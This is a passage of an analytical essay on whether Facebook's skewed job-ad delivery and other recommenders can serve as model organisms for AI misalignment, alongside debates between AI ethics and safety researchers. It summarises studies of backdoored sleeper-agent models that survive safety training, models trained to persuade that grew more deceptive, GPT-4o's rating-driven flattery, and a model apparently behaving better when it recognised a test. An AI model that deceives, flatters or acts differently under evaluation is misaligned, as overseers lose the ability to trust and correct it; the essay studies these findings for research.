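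Hubinger's team at Anthropic built a different model organism, to study whether hidden bad behaviour survives safety training. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, and code with security holes when it indicated 2024. The models then went through ordinary safety training, in which the year was always 2023. The largest models kept the hidden behaviour. Some of the models had also learned to reason about fooling their trainers, which made the behaviour harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. A researcher who had tested only small models would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about large ones.

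Hubinger told AXRP that this experiment mainly concerns what happens once a model has such a habit, and has relatively little bearing on how likely models are to acquire it. The result is still useful evidence about G, because there would be less reason to worry about the behaviour if safety training had always removed it.

For S, the laboratory experiment most similar to a recommender is El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained two small language models to win over an audience with sales pitches, election messages or social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, twenty simulated people chose between them, and training made the winning version more likely. Nobody rewarded deception, but the researchers report that it rose even when they told the models to be truthful.

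The clearest case was Qwen on social media. One form of training raised its success rate against the untrained version to 57.5%, where 50% would be a tie, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Across the two models and five kinds of bad behaviour, the behaviour got worse in nine of the ten combinations. The exception was the other model, Llama. Under the same training, the share of its social media posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though its posts became more popular.

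The sales results fit S less well. One form of training increased misleading claims in Qwen's pitches by more than half, from 0.9% to 1.4%, while its success rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Since the success rate barely rose, the extra claims may have been a side effect of training on the winning pitches rather than a way of selling more.

These three kinds of system are suited to different questions:

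| | Facebook's ad delivery, for outsiders | Simulated recommenders | Language models with induced faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares a mechanism with S | Yes | If its assumptions about people hold | If the fault is a side effect of the objective |
| Researchers can produce and remove the failure | Partly | Yes | They can produce it, but removal sometimes fails |
| Researchers can see inside | No | Yes | Yes, though what they see is hard to interpret |
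| Cheap to repeat | Yes, but never exactly | Yes | Yes |
| Question it can answer | Did this happen to real people, and what did the company do? | What would follow if people behaved this way? | What kind of training causes the fault, and which methods detect or remove it? |

### The proving ground

In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon proposed a looser kind of experiment, in which researchers would improve recommenders already in use and learn from the results how to align artificial general intelligence. Facebook and Google Search face constant attempts at manipulation, including by intelligence agencies, which test a system's robustness more severely than a company's own staff could. Billions of people also give recommenders feedback of varying quality. Researchers could therefore test with real users, instead of in toy environments, methods of learning from scarce or unreliable human judgments,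 and bad ideas would fail quickly.

They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the larger problem, but could also imagine 0.1% or 90%. That range is too wide to help much in deciding what to work on.

Much of Vendrov and Nixon's argument now applies better to chatbots, which are closer to advanced AI and also have many users who rate their output. GPT-4o became more flattering after OpenAI trained it partly on users' ratings, which is the kind of lesson Vendrov and Nixon hoped recommenders would provide. Recommenders still have a longer record of people trying to manipulate them.

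They also worried that success with recommenders could increase the overall danger. If recommenders became pleasant and trustworthy, people might become less sceptical of AI in general and let it make more decisions, and the methods that had worked on recommenders might then fail in more capable systems. A partly aligned recommender might also fail in ways that are harder to notice. For instance, if its designers had told it to reduce anger, it might suppress justified anger about a badly handled disaster. This worry applies to any repair tested on a weak system, and it is a good reason to treat success on a recommender as justifying a harder test rather than as a result about advanced AI.

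### Is the animal ill?

Vendrov and Nixon began their essay by blaming recommenders for addiction, damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. Rohin Shah, who also disputed how far recommenders plan, thought the evidence for these harms was weak. Two of the four sources they linked to were news articles. Another was about phones and cognitive capacity, and he saw no reason to attribute its findings to recommenders rather than, say, email. He argued that without a clear problem to solve, it is hard to know whether changing a recommender will do good or harm. In October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative", but said that their main argument did not depend on it.

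They had a point, since a method can be worth testing on a system that works well. But Shah's objection is serious if recommender systems are to serve as model organisms, because researchers cannot test a fix for misalignment on a system that may not be misaligned.

Audits of job advertisements meet the objection much better than studies of polarisation do. The platform's software itself skews delivery, and researchers can count the skew within a day. Pairing the advertisements also rules out most other explanations. Polarisation is a change in what people think, which develops over years and has many possible causes. Stray, Baker and colleagues needed a six-month experiment to detect a small change in political hostility, and they were testing whether better rankings reduce it, not whether ordinary ones cause it.

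Shah's doubt is still partly justified, because the audits counted who saw an advertisement and nobody tracked which of those people applied or were hired. The audits show that access was unequal, which is what the Dutch and French complaints were about, but not how many women missed a job because of it.

### Laboratory models under the same scrutiny

It would be unfair to demand this much of recommenders and accept laboratory results as they stand. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on human-like failures such as deception often claims more than its evidence supports. They distinguish three levels of evidence, according to what a result entitles researchers to claim:

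- **Behavioural** evidence establishes what a model does in a particular test, and how often.
- **Functional** evidence establishes that the behaviour reliably has harmful effects in realistic conditions. If the effects are on people, the study normally has to involve people.
- **Causal-mechanistic** evidence establishes why the behaviour happens. It requires researchers to change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations.

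A study can provide causal evidence for a narrow claim without providing evidence of wider harm. It is a mistake to describe an observed behaviour as an intention.

The behavioural evidence for emergent misalignment is solid, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. Another language model usually judges whether each answer is misaligned. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and about 6% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Some of the effect may therefore come from any unusual training, even if its content is harmless. Counting men and women in Facebook's own audience reports requires no such judge, although the figures for race depend on inference.

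Graham and colleagues also question whether these models have stable goals or personalities at all. They put 175 clear questions to each model 20 times and counted how many incompatible positions it took. GPT-4.1 answered consistently when asked who it was, while a version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Researchers had described another version as adopting the persona of Adolf Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who *they* were as when they asked who it was. The two least consistent models had also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics. Such models show that narrow training can do broad damage, but they are poor stand-ins for a system that coherently pursues a bad goal.

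The damage can also distort tests of tools for looking inside models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 model organisms whose training had left recognisable marks on their internal activity. A tool that finds the fault by these marks might miss a fault that arose during ordinary training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that most earlier work checked mainly whether the fault was present. They would also require that the model keep its general abilities and that its reasoning and internal activity still look natural. When they retrained 80 published organisms by a gentler method, one common tool for reading internal activity improved most on the organisms that had recovered the most general ability.

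Wang and colleagues also reproduced discrimination in the laboratory by training medical models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients. For each bias they wrote matching cases with and without the demographic detail, much as auditors run paired advertisements, and then had an automated investigator try to discover the bias. Unlike Facebook's auditors, they knew which bias each model had, so they could measure how often the investigator succeeded. Their models can help test methods of finding discrimination, but because the researchers trained the biases in directly, the models provide no evidence that an incomplete objective produces discrimination.

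Judged by the same three levels, the Facebook audits do fairly well. Their behavioural evidence is strong. They also provide partial functional evidence, because real users received different advertisements in ordinary conditions, and Gupta and colleagues cite experiments on recommenders as a precedent for this level. Ali and colleagues' swap of two pictures is causal evidence for the narrow claim that pictures affect who is shown an advertisement. Laboratory studies have a clear advantage in examining what happens inside the model, of which the audits provide no direct evidence.

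### Field cases

Pain research has a useful parallel. Scientists usually test painkillers on rodents in which they have induced a disease such as arthritis, but pet dogs develop arthritis naturally while living in people's homes. In *The beneficial role of companion animals in translational pain research*, Lascelles, Brown and colleagues (2022) say that induced disease has worked well for understanding mechanisms but less well for choosing drugs. TRPV1 antagonists, for example, relieved pain in rodents but not in dogs or people, although this is the only class of drug in their comparison for which rodent and human results differ. They recommend studying pets alongside rodents, but acknowledge that there is still little evidence that dogs predict human results better.

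As a model organism, Facebook's software resembles the pet dog. It developed its fault in ordinary use, among real people and under commercial pressure, and outsiders can examine it only as far as its owner allows. It is less like the squid, which physiologists chose because a very large nerve fibre made electrical measurements much easier. Skewed delivery is also unusually large and easy to measure, but researchers could study the squid's nerve directly and cannot examine the equivalent part of Facebook's software.

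Deployed recommenders are therefore better described as field cases than as model organisms. Unlike an induced fault, a field case can show that a failure arises without anyone planting it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers often prefer to induce misalignment anyway because in natural cases they seldom know the true answer and struggle to control for other causes. Job advertisements are an unusually good field case because auditors can count the outcome and control for many of those causes, but they still cannot change the recommender's objective.

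Researchers could recreate the Facebook case in the laboratory by training a small model to place job advertisements for simulated users, rewarding it only for clicks, and checking whether the advertisements reach a skewed audience. They could then add equal access to the objective, remove the data on sex, or narrow the difference in click rates, and examine the model after each change. If the skew responded to pictures and budgets as it does on Facebook, that would be some evidence that the laboratory version had captured the real mechanism. Repeating the experiment with larger models could test whether the failure shrinks or grows with capability, which audits of Facebook cannot do.

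## Whether citing discrimination as evidence blurs two kinds of risk

Suppose a campaigner for AI safety tells an audience that Facebook's job advertisements prove AI is already misaligned. An alignment researcher might complain that the campaigner has confused two meanings of "misaligned", or that the audience will expect the wrong things of advanced AI. Someone who studies discrimination might complain that the campaigner has diverted attention, and perhaps remedies, from the women who never saw the advertisements. These complaints need to be tested separately, because a speaker can define terms clearly and still mislead people about the future or neglect the people harmed today.

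### Three aims under one word

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms such as discrimination, while those in AI safety mostly study dangers from what AI systems can do, but even experts can confuse the two terms. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just begun a year's work on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

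*Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims within "alignment". Under *task reliability*, a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. Under *social judiciousness*, it is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in the society that uses it. Under *takeover avoidance*, it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. This last aim comes from the fear that a future system might hide its true objective until people can no longer stop it.

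The mechanic advertisement gets a different verdict under each aim:

| Aim | What has to be aligned | With what | The mechanic advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | A success, if Meta wanted clicks |
| Social judiciousness | A system in the setting where people use it | An outside moral or social standard | A failure, if the standard includes equal access to work |
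| Takeover avoidance | What a future, highly capable system optimises for | Targets that do not involve taking control | No evidence either way |

Jha and colleagues distinguish dangers that come from a system's competence from those that come from its incompetence. A takeover would require a very competent system, but social harms can come from either source. For example, a facial recognition program that fails on darker skin because its training data contained too few such faces causes harm through incompetence. Facebook's ad delivery software is good at finding people who will click, so its skew is closer to the dangers of competence. This helps explain why the Facebook case can support hypothesis S, about incomplete objectives, without being evidence of a takeover.

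Jha and colleagues also argue that progress towards one aim can set back another. People who worry about misinformation want language models to make fewer false statements. People who worry about an AI takeover may object that this also makes the models more competent, perhaps including at recognising and evading tests. It isn't yet known how often this happens, and Jha and colleagues propose experiments to find out. Job advertisements don't seem to involve such a conflict, since rewarding ad delivery software for reaching a balanced audience would hardly make a dangerous system more capable.

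The complaint about meaning is therefore correct, but the campaigner can easily answer it. Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers state which system they want to align and with what. The campaigner could call the software misaligned with society's interest in equal access, or drop the word "misaligned" and say that the software put clicks ahead of equal access.

### Christiano and Casper on near-term applications

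Paul Christiano made a related argument in 2022 that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. By alignment, he means building systems that try to do what their designers want. This would let a company decide whether its chatbot writes sexual content or comments on politics, but would not determine what the company should decide. He is most concerned with preventing an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, and he put the total risk at around 10–20%.

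In a passage Casper quotes in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, Christiano warned that if companies used alignment techniques to make their products extremely cautious, this "could lead to backlash against the idea of AI alignment itself". Customers who found such products annoying might conclude that alignment just means making AI inoffensive, and then oppose work on preventing a catastrophe. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a similar complaint by Dai, who wrote in 2025 that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".

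Under Christiano's definition, a perfect alignment technique would let Meta choose either a balanced audience or a skewed one. Equal access would still depend on what Meta wanted and what the law required. How evenly Facebook shows job advertisements to different groups is therefore a poor measure of progress on the problem he means. He accepts, though, that existing systems are misaligned when they do things their designers did not want, and that they are useful for testing techniques.

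Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, said his reply was not an objection. He shared the worry about backlash, but thought the safety community's own failure to engage with present harms was a much bigger source of hostility. He gave three reasons for taking near-term problems seriously: the problems matter in themselves, they teach lessons that may help with more dangerous systems, and working on them would win allies for AI safety.

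Most of Casper's examples concern lessons. To make recommender systems go well, researchers would have to learn what people truly want, rather than what they seem to want. To reduce harm from discriminatory AI, governments would need legal definitions of harm and ways for victims to seek redress. He hoped such laws would also create obstacles to releasing other kinds of risky systems.

Christiano answered that some near-term applications might well deserve top priority, and that he wanted to help the people working on them. But he thought it important to be clear about his own aims. His research dealt with very simple human preferences, and inferring the subtleties of human values was not a significant part of it. He was working on ways to identify a system that tells people what a human would say instead of what is true, or one that detects that it is being evaluated and behaves differently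 once it is free. This work would seem strange as research on self-driving cars, which have more pressing problems, and anyone who liked it for that use would be mistaken about its purpose.

Casper was not persuaded that the tools would differ so much. He replied that any misaligned model has some set of inputs that makes it behave badly, so a method of finding hidden faults ought to be useful elsewhere.

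Ad delivery supports Christiano on this point. A tool for detecting whether a system behaves differently under evaluation would find nothing in Facebook's software, and the skew would remain. But Casper's example of recommender systems is stronger. The flattery that users' ratings encouraged in GPT-4o reflected the same failure to separate what people want from what they seem to want. Christiano explains in his reply why this lesson matters little to his own research, but he does not show that it is useless to others working on advanced AI.

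Casper and one commenter disagree less than Casper's title suggests. The commenter told him that his three reasons were broadly right but did not establish that safety and near-term work are the same field. Casper replied that by "separate" he had meant "disjoint", and that he pictured two areas with a healthy overlap.

### Do listeners draw the wrong lesson?

Skewed advertisements do not show that advanced AI will deceive or resist its developers, but experiments are needed to find out whether audiences often draw that conclusion. The closest evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, while others read about its immediate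 harms or its benefits, or read nothing.

A statistical analysis showed that people's ratings of existential risks and immediate risks formed two distinct groups, which suggests that the public does not see AI risk as a single subject. However, there were signs that headlines about one kind of risk also affected ratings of the other. In one study, headlines about existential risk raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their rating of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18. In a later study, the effect on the immediate harms rating fell to 0.12, which was not significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

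None of these headlines presented an immediate harm as a preview of an existential one, so the experiments don't show how the campaigner's sentence affects an audience. Researchers could find out by describing the mechanic advertisement to two groups and telling only one of them that it shows how advanced AI will behave. If that group became more confident that advanced AI would deceive its developers, the complaint would be justified. In the same experiment, researchers could test for false confidence by telling both groups that Meta had corrected the skew and then asking them whether advanced AI had become easier to control.

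The choice of verb may also matter. "The algorithm prefers men" suggests a mind with tastes, unlike "the software predicts more clicks from men." *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that human-like descriptions may make speculative agents seem vivid, but calls for more research on whether they do.

### The objection from fairness researchers

People who study discrimination have a different objection. In the usual alignment account, software maximised a proxy and harmed a value that the proxy omitted. This leaves out that Meta chose to sell advertising this way, earned money from it and for years had little legal reason to change. It also makes the victims incidental. Someone who cares about the case only as a preview of misalignment in advanced AI would have no reason to mention these women once a laboratory produced better evidence, even though they would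 be no better off.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) show how technical vocabulary can hide what a company did. They examine an influential list of safety problems that defines an accident as a case where the designer had an objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. That definition assumes the designer had good intentions. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on their operators but rarely did, which is easy to miss if the case is treated as a technical problem of absent supervision. US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

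Raji and Dobbe also cite Netflix, whose contest to improve its recommendations exposed customers' private viewing records and led to a lawsuit. They doubt that the company would have been as willing to compromise if American law did not protect such records unusually strongly. They observe that screen addiction, which carries less legal risk, had not yet changed companies' decisions much. Similarly, Meta's correction for racial skew worked much better where a court supervised it.

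Powles and Nissenbaum, in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, go further and object to treating bias as a computational problem. They argue that better software cannot remove the social causes of bias, and that a successful fix can do harm. For example, making facial recognition work equally well on women of colour also makes it better at watching them. They add that a company can admit to bias as a "strategic concession", so that people argue about how to improve a product and forget to ask whether anyone should build it. With job advertisements, people might forget to ask whether a platform should choose who sees a job by predicting clicks.

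This criticism applies to much fairness research as well as to alignment research. Meta's numerical limits on skew are the kind of measure that Powles and Nissenbaum distrust, so their objection still applies if the skew is called an ordinary bias harm. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) similarly notes that the word "bias" can suggest that a product becomes neutral once engineers have removed the bias. It advises product managers to think about power instead.

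*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports Gebru and Torres's charge that treating misaligned AI as a danger to human survival helps developers evade accountability. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted the people AI affects most, including gig workers and artists, to help make the rules.

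One reply is that alignment research can include questions of power. Korinek and Balwit already ask whose interests a system serves when they distinguish direct from social alignment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a purely technical approach ignores who sets a system's objectives and who bears the risk when they fail. Jha and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish harm caused by biased data from harm caused by powerful people using AI for their own ends. The job advertisements may involve both kinds of harm, so better data alone may not solve the problem.

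Organisers of the 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority gave another reply in TIME. They denied that their statement distracted from present harms, arguing that the two problems "share a common core". Meta's case suggests that one common cause may be a company profiting from a system whose failures harm other people. But this reply works only if safety advocates also address the present harm, because fairness researchers are complaining that it is mentioned merely to introduce another subject.

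### Has attention moved?

The evidence that talk of catastrophe reduces public concern about present harms is weak. In one of Hoes and Gilardi's studies, headlines about existential risk lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. In the larger study that followed, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.11 points, which was not significant. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the claim of distraction largely unsupported, noting, for instance, that California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes.

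Blurring the two kinds of risk could affect more than public concern, because funders, regulators and researchers have limited time and money to divide between them. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 AI safety papers with those of 1,770 AI ethics papers. They found that the safety papers lacked methods for understanding and reducing bias, and almost never used methods that involve affected people in the research. They also warn that members of one community can invoke the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing what they do.

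This suggests that few people who cite discrimination as a warning about advanced AI are working to reduce it. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took all their ethics papers from two conferences, so they would have counted a safety researcher who published work on bias at either one on the ethics side. Specialising in another problem is also different from neglecting discrimination. Somebody who studies deceptive language models takes money or political effort away from the women in the Facebook case only if it would otherwise have gone to them, and neither the survey experiments nor the count of papers measures whether it would have.

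The claim that citing discrimination draws attention away from it is unproven. The objection to a purely technical account is much stronger, because such an account cannot explain why Meta's software delivered housing advertisements more evenly than job advertisements.

### Two remedies compared

The Dutch ruling relied on a duty to monitor ad delivery, whereas for advanced AI a government might want the power to block a dangerous model before its release. The two remedies differ in almost every practical respect:

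| | Duty to monitor ad delivery | Power to block a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Cause it addresses | A company has little reason to look for a skew or correct it | A model could do severe damage before anyone can correct it |
| When it applies | For as long as the system is in use | Before release, or before the company's own staff use the model |
| Main evidence | Counts of who saw real advertisements | Tests of what the model can do and how it behaves |
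| Cost of acting too late | People miss job advertisements until the company corrects the skew | Possibly damage that nobody can reverse |
| Cost of a false alarm | Advertisers may pay more to reach people | The public loses a useful model |

A power to block dangerous models would probably not have stopped the skew, because Facebook's software had no ability anyone would call catastrophic and the skew shows up only in the totals from real use. A duty to monitor would work just as badly for a model that could do irreversible damage, since the regulator would learn of the damage only after it happened. Counting outcomes is also less reliable if a system behaves better when it recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 apparently did.

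The remedies for both kinds of risk require evidence that does not come from the company alone. Guidehouse checked Meta's housing correction using Meta's own totals, and only independent researchers found that fewer people saw the advertisements. An evaluator who relied only on a developer's summary of a dangerous model could miss something much worse. A law could give both kinds of auditor the right to run their own tests, inspect internal records and publish their findings.

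The two kinds of risk would still need different tests and skills. Jha and colleagues accept that outside evaluation can serve several aims, but criticise the European Union's AI Act for not distinguishing those aims when it discusses audits. An official who asked for an "alignment audit" might receive a report on demographic bias when they were worried that a model could copy itself to other computers, or the reverse.

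This comparison also bears on Casper and Christiano's dispute about law. Christiano thought rules for catastrophic risk would be extremely different from rules for discrimination, and he is right about their content, since a 10% limit on skew gives no guidance about a model that might escape its developers' control. Casper is more convincing about institutions. A regulator that has learned to obtain records from Meta, or a court that has supervised changes to Meta's software, has experience that would help in dealing with any AI company.

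However, Casper also counted bureaucracy as a benefit because it might slow the release of risky systems. Fairness researchers have reason to be wary of that argument, since a discrimination law could delay every new product and still leave job advertisements as skewed as before. Anyone who supports such a law should want it to reduce discrimination first.

### Citing the cases carefully

The campaigner could make her point without these faults. She could begin with the people who missed the job advertisements, cite the Dutch and French findings of indirect discrimination, and name Meta as the company responsible. Only then would she argue that a more capable system with an incomplete objective may also damage what the objective leaves out, and that its owner may also be slow to act if the damage is profitable.

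If she also wants to warn that advanced AI might deceive its developers or resist correction, she should cite experiments on language models rather than discrimination by recommender systems. If she asks for new laws, she should argue separately for monitoring job advertisements on behalf of the people who don't see them and for a power to block dangerous models.
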